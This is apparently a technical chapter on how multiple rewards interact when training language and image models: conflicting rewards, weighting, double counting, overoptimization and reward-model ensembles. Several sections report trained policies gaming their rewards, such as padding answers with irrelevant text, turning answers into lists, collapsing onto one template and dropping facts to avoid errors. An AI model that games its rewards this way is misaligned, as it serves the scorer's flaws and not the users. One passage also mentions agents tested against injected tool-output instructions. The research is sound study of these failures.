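Correlation measures only how well a straight line describes the relation between two rewards. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of replies of 50, 150 and 250 words, and their clarity scores are 0, 1 and 0 respectively, because short replies skip steps and long ones ramble. Length determines clarity, yet their correlation is zero. A scatter plot, or the average clarity for each range of lengths, would show the relation.

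This cannot happen with two yes/no rewards, because their correlation and the two success rates p and q fix the joint success rate:

joint success rate = pq + ρ√[ p(1 − p) q(1 − q) ]

With three qualities, individual success rates and pairwise correlations no longer determine how often all the qualities appear together. Suppose the qualities are correctness, brevity and politeness. Under one policy, a quarter of the outputs have none of them and the rest have exactly two, with each pair equally common. Under another, a quarter have all three and the rest have exactly one, with each quality equally common. Under both policies, each quality appears in half the outputs and every pairwise correlation is zero, but the joint success rate is 0% under the first and 25% under the second. The procedure includes counting the full combinations because only that count reveals the difference. For graded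 rewards, the developer first has to choose the score at which each quality counts as good enough for the job.

Results from Hu and colleagues show what such a count can add. They tested agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools, on 400 cases. Each case had one clean run and one with a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The joint score for a case was zero if the attack succeeded, and otherwise the agent's average task success across the two runs. Before training, their smallest model completed 10% of the tasks in clean runs and 6.25% under attack, an average of 8.1%, and attacks succeeded in 8% of cases. If attacks had succeeded equally often whether or not the agent completed its tasks, the average joint score would have been 0.92 × 8.1%, or 7.5%. It was 6.1%, so attacks succeeded more often in cases where the agent completed its tasks. After GRPO training, the same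 calculation predicts 14.3%, and the measured score was 14.9%. These gaps amount to only about five cases before training and two after, so the pattern may be chance.

A model can also learn to predict the full combination of rewards. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that does this for tasks where rewards build up over many steps. For each available action, the network produces a set of sample outcomes, each listing the future total of every reward. The tests used mazes and a policy that moved at random. In one maze, collecting one reward ruled out the other. Another gave both rewards or neither, and a third had four rewards with more complicated relations. After 1.25 million frames of training, 200 sampled predictions closely matched 200 real outcomes in each maze.

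The extra information did not reliably improve play. On six Atari games, the network matched or beat a method that predicts only the average of each reward, but in several of them it did not beat a method that predicts the distribution of the total score without splitting it into separate rewards. Zhang and colleagues suspect that performance in these games may not be related to the joint distribution. This is plausible because their agent chose the action with the highest expected total, which depends only on the average of each reward. For a language model that gets all its rewards at the end of a reply, sampling replies and counting the combinations of rewards gives the same kind of information without a second network.

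## Recognizing outputs damaged by conflicting rewards

Developers have to look for the harm done by conflicting rewards in the outputs, such as an answer padded with true but irrelevant sentences, or a picture that lacks one of the objects the user asked for. To find the cause, they need to know whether one output could have earned both rewards, and whether the model ever produces such an output.

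### Padded, blunt and incomplete answers

In an early case, described in 2023, Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, a small language model by today's standards, to answer ambiguous factual questions using passages supplied with each question. One reward model scored the relevance of each part of a sentence (the text between commas or semicolons), another the factual accuracy of each sentence, and a third the completeness of the whole answer. They then repeated the training with each reward left out in turn. The table's first two columns show the share of sentence parts or sentences in which the reward model detected no error. The completeness score has no fixed scale.

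| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 96.7 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 101.8 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179.3 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78.1 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 93.9 |

Removing any one of the three rewards lowered the model's score on that reward and changed its answers in a recognizable way. One question asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012. The passages put the cost of the whole disaster at about $2 billion, including compensation, refloating, towing and scrapping, but did not give the cost of raising the ship alone. With all three rewards, the model described the accident, then gave the total and what it covered.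 Without the relevance reward, it recounted the salvage stage by stage and gave the total twice. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly but wrongly that raising the ship had cost about $2 billion. Without the completeness reward, it left out the accident and gave the delivery date of a sister ship, the *Costa Pacifica*, as the *Costa Concordia*'s.

Each relevant part of a sentence earned 0.3, each irrelevant part lost 0.3, and each factually correct sentence earned 0.5. Ignoring completeness, a true but irrelevant sentence with two parts changed the total by 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Without the relevance reward, the same sentence earned 0.5, so the model gained by padding its output with more text copied from the passages.

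Wu and colleagues also varied the relevance weight while keeping the other two fixed. At weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the two-part irrelevant sentence earns a net reward of −0.3, −0.1 and +0.1. As the weight fell, average answer length rose from 75 to 99 to 110. The share of sentence parts judged relevant fell from 64% to 51% to 43%, while the share of sentences judged factual rose from 76% to 82% to 86%. A developer can calculate the net reward for one extra sentence before training and may find that the rewards favor padding.

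The rewards also conflicted during training. Relevance rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance reward favours leaving out anything doubtful, whereas the completeness reward favours including it. This conflict did not make the sum a bad objective, since the model trained on all three rewards finished well ahead of its starting point on factuality and completeness, and no worse on relevance.

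Some of the competition may have come from mistakes in the scores. The relevance reward model's labels matched the human annotators' on only 70% of sentence parts. Wu and colleagues examined 20 mismatches, and all involved background information, which the reward model sometimes penalized when people considered it relevant. A two-sentence answer to the question about the ship could say that the disaster cost about $2 billion in all and that the passages do not give a separate cost for raising the ship. This answer would be relevant and true, and most readers would probably find it complete.

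### Images with missing objects

Prompts for image models often ask for several things, such as objects, colours, numbers and positions. *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (Wi, Kim and Kim, 2026) gives each of these concepts its own reward. In one example, the prompt included a spider, three hammers and the colour grey, and optimizing for grey often produced images without the spider or the hammers.

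To measure such conflicts, they generated ten images for each prompt in ConceptMix, a benchmark whose prompts combine two to eight concepts. They then calculated the within-prompt correlation between each pair of concept rewards across the ten images. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, and in a version of it trained with an adaptation of GRPO, the share of negatively correlated pairs rose sharply as the prompts grew more complex. Across these two models and a third trained with their own correlation-based weights, the models with more negative correlations produced fewer images that contained everything requested.

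These measurements support a link between complexity and conflict, but they do not establish how strong it is. With only ten images per prompt, pairs of unrelated concepts will come out negative by chance about as often as positive. A concept that appears in all ten images cannot form a negative pair, and simple prompts tend to have more such concepts. So if the share of negative pairs is taken over all pairs, it would rise with complexity even if the concepts never interfered with each other.

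A low joint success rate is also weaker evidence of conflict than it looks, because independent failures can produce one too. Wi and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3.5 satisfied the whole prompt in 70.0% of images when there were two concepts, but only 4.3% when there were eight. The average image got 83.7% of the concepts right with two and 65.7% with eight. If concepts failed independently at those rates, the whole prompt would be satisfied in about 70% of images with two concepts (0.837²) and 3.5% with eight (0.657⁸), which is almost the same decline.

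This calculation treats every concept and every prompt as equally difficult. The expected joint rate is lower if some concepts are harder than others, and higher if some prompts are. These effects could hide conflicts on particular prompts, such as the one with the spider. A developer who suspects a conflict on a prompt should look at the combinations the model produces for it rather than rely on the benchmark total.

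### When a larger weight does not help

A natural response to a weak score is to increase its weight. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on language models that turn a written description of a business process into a diagram. They scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

- Syntactic quality is the average score on 16 drawing rules, such as having a start and an end.
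- Pragmatic quality estimates how easy the diagram is to read from 15 measures of its size and complexity.
- Semantic quality measures how closely the diagram matches a reference diagram.

Outputs that the software could not convert into a diagram received −1. The models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion, first learned from example diagrams. Reinforcement learning then either weighted the three qualities equally or gave one three-fifths of the total weight and the other two a fifth each. The training method, GSPO, compares totals within a group, as GRPO does, and each group had four outputs. The results come from one output for each of 105 new descriptions, with scores averaged over the valid diagrams only.

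| Model | Emphasis | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama | Syntactic | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama | Pragmatic | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama | Semantic | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen | Equal | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen | Syntactic | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen | Pragmatic | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
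| Qwen | Semantic | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

The emphasized score was higher than the equal-weight result in only one of the six cases, Qwen's pragmatic score. The largest drop came when Llama was trained with extra weight on syntax. Its syntactic score fell from 0.926 to 0.662, and it produced similar diagrams with similar errors regardless of the description.

A real trade-off would have raised the emphasized score and lowered the others. We can check for one by scoring both models with the syntax-heavy weights. The Llama model trained with those weights averages 0.6 × 0.662 + 0.2 × 0.884 + 0.2 × 0.551 = 0.684 per valid diagram. The model trained with equal weights averages 0.861, so it does better on the syntax-heavy objective than the model trained on that objective.

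If invalid outputs count as −1, the equal-weight model does better in this comparison in five of the six cases, although for Qwen's syntactic weighting the difference depends on two invalid outputs. In these five cases, the new weights did not require the low scores. The exception is again Qwen's pragmatic weighting, where the diagrams were easier but broke more rules, which looks like a real trade-off, at least within what the model could learn.

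Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the four outputs in a group may hardly differ on the heavily weighted quality, so comparing them gives mostly noise. Second, all three scores are for the same diagram, so a change that improves one can break something the others depend on. They recommend equal weights as the default.

Their results call for caution because two settings with mathematically identical equal-weight rewards, implemented in separate code, produced different scores. Llama's syntactic score was 0.926 with one and 0.869 with the other. When training started from models that had not seen the example diagrams, the same two settings gave 0.664 and 0.839, a difference of more than 0.17. Equal weights can therefore lead to almost the same collapse as syntax-heavy ones. The significance tests do not account for variation between repeated training runs, because they only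 compare scores across test descriptions.

Among the models that had not seen the examples, the score given extra weight was higher than in the first equal-weight run in five of six cases and higher than in the second in three of six. The experiments show that raising a weight is an unreliable way to improve a quality. They do not show that equal weights are generally better, because testing that would take several training runs for each setting.

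When invalid outputs received 0 instead of −1, Qwen collapsed in another way, drawing nearly the same simple diagram for every description. The diagrams were very easy to read, with a pragmatic score of 0.964, but their syntactic scores clustered around 0.750, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Rombach and colleagues describe this template as a strategy that earned a high reward, but its three scores average 0.754, against 0.793 for the more varied diagrams of the model trained with the −1 penalty. Here too, training had missed a better solution, even as measured by the equal-weight sum.

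### One reward falls while the total rises

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied training in which easy objectives kept improving while others got worse. They trained three Qwen models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems, using yes/no rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared seven existing ways of combining the rewards, including fixed weights and the changing weights of Lu, Wang and colleagues. Under both of these, a Qwen2.5 model already trained to follow instructions quickly lost accuracy as it gained conciseness and clarity. Other methods preserved accuracy but did little to improve conciseness or clarity. The problem depended on the model, since a Qwen3 model could improve on all three rewards under the same training procedures.

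Their explanation starts with an idealized training step that multiplies the probability of each output by e^(ηR), where R is the output's total reward and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This changes each probability by a factor of about 1 + η(R − mean of R). Averaging a reward over the new probabilities gives

change in average r1 ≈ η × covariance of r1 and R

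where the covariance is taken within each prompt and averaged over prompts. With a weighted sum of two rewards, it has two parts:

cov(r1, R) = w1 var(r1) + w2 cov(r1, r2)

The variance term raises the reward. If the rewards conflict, the other term lowers it, and the reward falls overall when that term is larger.

The four answers to "How many minutes are there in three and a half days?" illustrate this. Two were right and long, one was wrong and short, and one was right and short. Correctness had a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.167 with brevity. With weights of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, the covariance of correctness with the total is 0.25 − 0.083 = 0.167, so correctness rises. If the weight on brevity is 2, that covariance becomes 0.25 − 0.333 = −0.083, and correctness falls. The right, short answer still has the highest total, but the wrong, short answer now scores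 higher than both of the right, long ones.

The outcome depends on whether the model can produce the right, short answer. If all four answers start out equally likely and we repeat the update with these weights, correctness dips from 75% to about 74%, then climbs towards 100% as the right, short answer takes over. Without that answer, the wrong, short one takes over and correctness falls towards zero. At first, correctness falls and the total rises in both cases, so their training curves look the same. Lu and Jiang note that the covariance can change sign as the policy changes, so a reward that falls early may recover and one that rises early may later fall.

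The formula is exact only for very small steps that adjust the probability of each output separately. In a real network, making one output more likely also affects similar ones. Lu and Jiang extend the result to the kind of update GRPO uses, under several conditions, one of which is that GRPO's limit on update size doesn't remove too much of the training signal.

One of their measurements is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They compared the gradients of the rewards, the directions in parameter space that would raise each reward fastest. They found hardly any gradients pointing in opposing directions, which would be a standard sign of conflict. If no two gradients oppose each other, a small enough step along their weighted sum cannot lower any of the rewards. The gradients became nearly perpendicular as training went on, so noise in the estimates could have hidden a weak but persistent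 conflict. The optimizer, which rescales gradients before applying them, may also have changed the direction of the step. Either way, a gradient check that finds no conflict does not rule out damage.

One remedy, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation, keeps a running estimate of the covariance between each reward and the training signal the outputs receive. When the estimate falls below a target, the method raises that reward's weight. The targets were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the other two rewards. With the settings used, a shortfall of 0.10 raises a weight by about 0.5% per step, or 65% over a hundred steps.

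On the Qwen3 model, this gave the highest accuracy of all the methods, with competitive conciseness and clarity. On the two Qwen2.5 models, a method that treats conciseness and clarity as constraints reached slightly higher accuracy after 500 steps but did worse on both qualities. When Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with GRPO, three of the existing methods kept higher accuracy on the Qwen2.5 models, but each had a serious weakness elsewhere.

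The results suggest that the method gives a better balance on small models doing maths, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from tracking covariance. The fixed-weight comparison weighted the three rewards equally, while the new method had a much higher target for accuracy and raised the weight on accuracy fastest. A larger fixed weight on accuracy might have produced much of the same improvement, and comparing the two would be a useful next test.

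### Telling a real trade-off from a training problem

The developer can take a prompt on which one reward has fallen and try to write an output that deserves a high score on both rewards. Sometimes this is impossible. For example, an answer cannot quote a 200-word passage in full and stay under 100 words. That prompt involves a real trade-off, and the developer has to decide how much of each quality to give up. A prompt for a picture of a grey spider next to three hammers involves no such trade-off, because one picture can show everything requested.

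If a suitable output exists, the next step is to run it through the reward functions. A good answer that scores badly points to a fault in the scoring, such as the relevance model's mistakes about background information. Correcting the scorer would remove the fault, while changing the weights would only reduce its influence.

If the output scores well, the developer should find out how often the model produced anything like it before training. When a share q of outputs satisfies both rewards, the chance that a group of n outputs contains at least one is

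1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At Stable Diffusion's 4.3% success rate on eight-concept prompts, the chance of at least one success is about 50% in a group of 16 samples and 16% in a group of four. The true figures are probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier prompts. If 300 samples for one prompt contain no success, the success rate for that prompt is probably below 1%.

An idealized update like Lu and Jiang's can only change the probabilities of outputs the model could already produce. A real network can do somewhat more, since it may learn about grey from one image and about hammers from another, and then combine them. But training is much less likely to find a combination that never appears in the samples. Giving the model examples to imitate can help. In the first equal-weight setting of Rombach and colleagues, Llama's syntactic score was 0.926 when it had learned from example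 diagrams and 0.664 when it had not. The examples did not significantly improve Qwen's syntactic score, and its semantic score was lower with them.

The remaining possibility is that training has made outputs with both qualities rarer. Comparing the average total reward of the current model with that of an earlier version, on the same prompts and with the same reward weights, helps to locate the fault. If the earlier version scores higher, training has moved away from its objective, and a smaller step size or an earlier stopping point may help. If the current version scores higher, the reward weights favour the damaged outputs, and the developer needs different weights or a different way of combining the rewards, unless the decline is temporary.

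The same damage can have several causes, so the table lists the likeliest one and a check that would confirm it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers fill up with true but irrelevant material | Each extra sentence earns more than it loses | Add up the rewards for one such sentence |
| Answers become short and direct but less accurate | Brevity or relevance outweighs accuracy | Covariance of accuracy with the total |
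| One requested item disappears when another appears | The model rarely combines the two | Combinations produced for that prompt |
| Few outputs have every quality, though each is common | Separate failures add up | Product of the individual success rates |
| A score falls after its weight goes up | Unstable training or variation between runs | Old and new models scored with the new weights, then a repeat run |
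| Different prompts get nearly identical outputs | Collapse onto one template | Spread of each score across prompts |
| A good output gets a low score | Error in a reward model or rule | Human judgement of the same output |

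## Recognizing rewards that count the same thing twice

Two rewards can be positively correlated without counting the same thing twice. Pupils who solve one algebra question in an exam usually solve the next one too, but it is reasonable to add the marks because each question takes separate work. If the exam repeats a question by mistake, the marks are also correlated, but pupils earn them twice for the same work. Similarly, a developer who adds a reward for helpfulness to one for completeness may be rewarding two qualities, or one quality under two names.

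### How much influence each reward has

Suppose a developer standardizes each reward, shifting and rescaling it so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the outputs for a prompt. If ρjk is the correlation between rewards j and k, the covariance of the total R with reward k is

cov(R, rk) = wk + the sum over every other reward j of wj × ρjk

The first term is the reward's own weight. The remaining terms add influence from rewards that rise with it and subtract influence for rewards that conflict with it.

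With weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, the first reward's covariance with the weighted sum is 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, and the second's is 0.5 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.1. In Lu and Jiang's idealized training step, this covariance determines how fast each average reward rises, so the two rise at nearly the same rate despite the two-to-one weighting.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer meant the weights to do. If they mean that one point of the first reward is worth two points of the second, the sum applies that exchange rate whatever the correlation. But if the developer wanted the first reward to rise twice as fast as the second, no positive weights will achieve it. Even with a weight of 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, their covariances with the total are 1 and 0.6. Reaching two to one would take a weight of about −0.14 on the second reward, which penalizes a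 quality the developer wants.

Double counting more obviously harms rewards outside the overlap. Suppose a developer gives equal weights to safety, helpfulness, completeness and detail, but the last three all measure the same quality. An answer that is one point better on that quality gains three points in the total, enough to outweigh a two-point loss of safety. If the developer wanted safety and helpfulness to count equally, giving each of the three duplicates a third of safety's weight restores the balance.

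### How a shared error grows

Scores can also overlap because the scorers make the same mistake. Suppose three reward models score correctness, clarity and completeness. Each score combines a part of its own, which has a variance of 1, with a bias towards long answers, which has a variance of 0.25. The bias is identical in all three scores, and the other parts are unrelated.

Suppose a developer adds three scores, each made up of an independent part with variance 1 and a shared bias with variance 0.25. In a single score, the bias accounts for 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the variance. When the scores are added, the independent parts partly cancel, and their variances add up to 3. The bias is the same in every score, so it triples and its variance becomes nine times as large, or 2.25. It now makes up about 43% of the total variance of 5.25. With ten such scores, it would make up 71%. Averaging the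 scores gives the same percentages, because it shrinks the bias and everything else equally.

The correlation between any two of these scores is only 0.2, so a developer who looks for highly correlated pairs would probably miss the problem.

The same arithmetic explains why it helps to have several examiners. If the shared part is the real quality of an essay and the separate parts are each examiner's whims, adding three marks raises the share of variance that reflects quality from 20% to 43%. The correlation between examiners is again 0.2, so correlation alone cannot distinguish a case where adding the scores amplifies an error from one where it amplifies a useful signal. Editing the output can reveal which case applies. If adding a true but useless paragraph raises an answer's scores for correctness, clarity and completeness alike, the three scorers share a bias towards length.

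### When more reward stops helping

Training a policy on an imperfect score often improves its outputs at first and then makes them worse, an effect called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this effect with one reward model at a time. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied it with combined rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which they believed was the first study to do so.

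Researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from a dataset called DailyDialog. Two rewards compared its line with the one in the original conversation. METEOR measures how well the words, synonyms and phrasing match. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier labels both lines as having the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

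The quality score averaged three other measures of matching wording and three measures of variety and length. It was chosen because it showed overoptimization of both rewards, and was not intended to model human preferences.

Moskovitz and colleagues first trained on each of the two rewards alone, with five runs per reward and no penalty for drifting from the original model. In both cases, quality rose and then fell, and they called the reward level at the peak a proxy point. They then pooled the measurements from all the runs, fitted a surface that predicted quality from both rewards together, and found its highest point. This joint point differed from the two points found separately, which they attributed to correlation between the rewards.

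Correlation between two rewards can change how far training on one of them keeps improving quality. Suppose both rewards start at 0, and quality is highest when both are at 1 and falls with the squared distance from that point. If training on the first reward leaves the second at 0, quality peaks when the first reaches 1. If the second rises by 0.6 for every point of the first, quality peaks later, when the first reaches about 1.18, because the second is still rising toward 1.

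A value interaction could also move the peak. If matching wording matters more when the intent matches too, the best METEOR level depends on the intent score, even if training on one reward never changes the other. Moskovitz and colleagues gave no correlation coefficient and did not compare pairs of rewards with different correlations, so their result does not show that correlation moved the limits. It is still a good reason to look for the limits jointly.

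They then used the joint point to set thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Their method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring it to reach the thresholds. If D is the distance from the original model, the objective is

−D + μ1 (METEOR − 0.23) + μ2 (intent − 0.48)

The policy tries to raise this quantity. The weights μ1 and μ2, called Lagrange multipliers, change during training:

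1. Sample replies from the policy and compare each average reward with its threshold.
2. Raise the multiplier of any reward below its threshold, and lower that of any reward above it.
3. Update the policy using the new mixture of rewards.

In one version, μ-PPO, the multipliers cannot be negative, so training stops encouraging a reward once it is high enough. Another version, ξ-PPO, allows negative multipliers, so training pushes a reward back down if it gets too high.

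μ-PPO and ξ-PPO both achieved higher quality scores than ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the fixed weights were the best of ten settings and finding the thresholds also took ten runs. ξ-PPO scored slightly higher than μ-PPO, whose intent score continued to rise past the threshold. A version that maximized both rewards while capping them was less stable and scored lower. For ξ-PPO, raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% reduced quality, and the joint thresholds worked better than those found one reward at a time. In runs three times as long, ξ-PPO maintained quality better than PPO with fixed weights, although one run became unstable at about twice the usual length.

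Another variant needed no preliminary runs because it checked the quality score during training and adjusted the thresholds in response. It also beat fixed weights when the researchers added a third reward, BLEU, another measure of matching wording. But BLEU was already one of the six parts of the quality score in the main experiments. If the researchers kept that score, training on BLEU directly raised part of it, which makes this experiment a weaker test of overoptimization.

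The sample replies suggest that a higher quality score did not mean much better conversation. In one dialogue, a doctor offers to examine a patient with a sore throat, and the next reply should come from the patient. A reply containing a request for the other person's name and the words "Moth Moth" scored 0.60. The highest-scoring reply, at 0.70, was a question about fever that a doctor would ask a patient.

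*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later found a problem with the thresholds themselves. It tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, using one reward model for training and a larger one in place of human judgement. The method kept the training reward near its threshold, but the larger model's score continued to change, and training was unstable. A fixed reward level therefore does not guarantee a fixed level of quality. The experiment did not test how correlation affects thresholds, because the method limited only one reward.

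### Reward models with the same blind spots

Some developers train several reward models to score the same quality, then combine their scores. The overlap in such an ensemble is intentional, and combining the scores helps as long as the models' errors differ.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for variance among the five scores. To imitate disagreement between human annotators, they also reversed 25% of the preference labels in some runs. When they picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when labels were reversed. In reinforcement learning, the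 same two rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of T5, a language model, from different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, making 25 for every task and model size. These reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about the outputs of policies trained to score well. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed with each other more, including when they overrated an output.

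Ensembles with different pretraining seeds therefore worked better. In one test, the largest reward models selected summaries of Reddit posts, and an even larger reward model compared them with summaries from the starting policy. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% when the choice came from an ensemble that shared a pretraining seed, and 90% when it came from an ensemble with different pretraining seeds.

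Even the more varied ensembles rewarded bad habits. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after training with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when models were trained for quality. When models were trained for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong.

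None of the three rules that Coste and colleagues used to combine reward models can catch an error that all the models share. Suppose three models score an answer 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and turning the answer into a list adds 0.3 to each score. The average and the lowest score both rise by 0.3. A variance penalty doesn't offset the increase, because it depends only on how much the models disagree, and that hasn't changed.

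The way each team judged its results may explain part of the difference. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, one large reward model both supplied the preference labels and scored the trained policies. If that model gave lists higher scores, an ensemble that learned to do the same would have looked accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues used preference data from human annotators. They detected less reward hacking with a judge trained on the same data as the ensemble than with a separate language model that compared the answers. To detect an error shared across an ensemble, a developer needs a judge that is unlikely to make the same error.

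Unfamiliar outputs are one source of shared errors. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, a reward model picked the better of two responses 76% of the time when every word in them was plausible given the model's training data, but 58% of the time when some words were not. Responses with implausible words became more common as training went on. When four reward models were combined in an ensemble, they still overrated unfamiliar responses together.

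Ensembles that use less compute may make this worse, because their members have more in common. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which the members share one network and differ only in their final layers. It cites a comparison in which ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own small set of adjustments throughout the network (LoRA). This fits the finding about pretraining seeds, although neither result shows how different the members need to be.

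### Subtracting verbosity

Developers who know what error their rewards share can try to subtract it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this for ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM is a reward model that scores 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network chooses the weights for each prompt, so that safety can count for more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer. Most of the scores were highly correlated with verbosity, and the weights could not be negative, so without the subtraction any combination of those scores would also have favoured long answers.

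Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted each reward:

adjusted ri = ri − λi × verbosity

They chose each λi so that the adjusted reward had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers. For standardized scores and ordinary correlation, λi is simply the correlation itself. If helpfulness has a correlation of 0.6 with verbosity, then subtracting 0.6 times the verbosity score leaves a covariance of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. (Wang and colleagues used the correlation between ranks, which generally gives a slightly different λi.)

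ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, while a conventional reward model built on the same base model scored 83.6. The comparison doesn't show how much the verbosity adjustment contributed, because ArmoRM also learned from many more kinds of ratings and used weights that changed with the prompt.

The adjustment removes everything that rises and falls with verbosity, including real quality, since a complete proof is often longer than an incomplete one. In the example above, an answer two standard deviations more verbose than average loses 1.2 points of helpfulness, whether the extra text is padding or necessary steps. The correlation is also zero only on the reference data, and it may drift from zero as the policy learns.

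Length may not be the only shared error. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, on prompts from a different source than its training data. A larger reward model's ratings rose modestly when they used ODIN to choose the best of several answers, but fell when they used it to train a policy. They concluded that correcting for length alone was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

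### Splitting preferences into orthogonal directions

Instead of correcting rewards that overlap, a developer can construct new ones that are uncorrelated from the start. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, did this with about 550,000 pairs of answers, in which a person or a language model had marked one as better. They proceeded as follows:

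1. Run both answers through a language model and record the list of numbers with which the model represents each one internally.
2. Subtract the rejected answer's numbers from the chosen answer's.
3. Find the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. This is principal component analysis.
4. Treat each direction as a reward, which scores an answer by how far it lies in that direction.

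This produced 2,048 rewards for the smaller of their reward models. The scores in any two directions are uncorrelated across the differences in the dataset, so the terms for the other rewards in the covariance formula are zero, and only the reward's own weight multiplied by its variance remains. Luo and colleagues adapted the rewards to a new user by giving more weight to the directions that best predicted that user's choices in a few examples.

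Some directions matched recognizable preferences. With the smaller model, a conventional single reward picked the better answer in 69.0% of comparisons about humour and 50.6% of those about user-friendliness. One of the new directions scored 96.4% and 79.8% on the same tests, the best of the first 100 directions in both categories. A mathematically separate direction can therefore correspond to more than one human quality. On safety, none of the 100 did better than the conventional reward.

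Choosing the best of 100 directions also inflates the scores. Some categories had little more than 80 comparisons. If all 100 directions were no better than chance and the researchers could reverse any of them, the best would still get about 65% of 80 comparisons right. The result for humour is far above that, but small leads over the conventional reward are weak evidence that a direction is better.

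Luo and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect principal components to capture preferences, but the argument is flawed. They approximate 1 − σ(x) as 1/2 + cx, where σ is the logistic function used to train reward models. The argument works only if c is positive, but c is −1/4, so the only support for the method is its test results.

### Overlap that needs no correction

Developers can make rewards uncorrelated by using orthogonal directions or by whitening, which transforms the rewards during training, but the value of one quality can still depend on another. For example, clear instructions in a recipe are worth little if the recipe calls for ten times too much salt, even when clarity and accurate quantities are uncorrelated across the model's recipes. Developers therefore still have to check for additive independence.

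Rewards can overlap because good outputs tend to be good in several ways. A programmer who understands a task will probably write code that is both correct and easy to maintain. Zhang, Liu and colleagues assume that scores for separate attributes, taken together, correlate positively with overall preference, since people usually choose answers with better attributes. Removing that correlation could remove part of what the developer wants to reward.

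To find out which kind of overlap two rewards have, the developer can collect pairs of outputs that score the same on the first reward but differently on the second, then have people compare them without seeing the scores. If people prefer the higher-scoring output in most pairs, the second reward adds something, and the developer can keep its weight despite the correlation. If they have no preference, the second reward may be a duplicate. Repeating the comparison with the two rewards swapped helps rule out that the second reward measures something nobody wants.

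Duplicate rewards can still be worth keeping. If two scores measure the same quality with equally large, unrelated errors, their average has half the error variance of either one. The developer can use that average as a single reward and give it the weight the quality deserves.

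## Choosing a rule that respects the dependence

A weighted sum can go wrong in several ways, and each needs a different fix. One quality may be worthless without another, or every quality may matter to some degree. The weights may suit the start of training but not the end, or the training examples may push the model in opposite directions. A developer can't determine which of these applies from a correlation between the rewards.

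### Gating a quality that is worthless alone

Suppose a developer gives correctness a weight of 1 and gives layout, tone and brevity 0.4 each, with every reward scored 0 or 1. A wrong but tidy answer then scores 1.2, while a correct answer with none of the style qualities scores 1.0. If style has no value in a wrong answer, this ranking is backwards. A gate multiplies the style rewards by correctness:

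R = correctness + correctness × 0.4 × (layout + tone + brevity)

The wrong answer now scores 0, the plain correct one still scores 1.0, and a correct answer with all the style qualities scores 2.2. If the main reward is graded, the gate needs a threshold.

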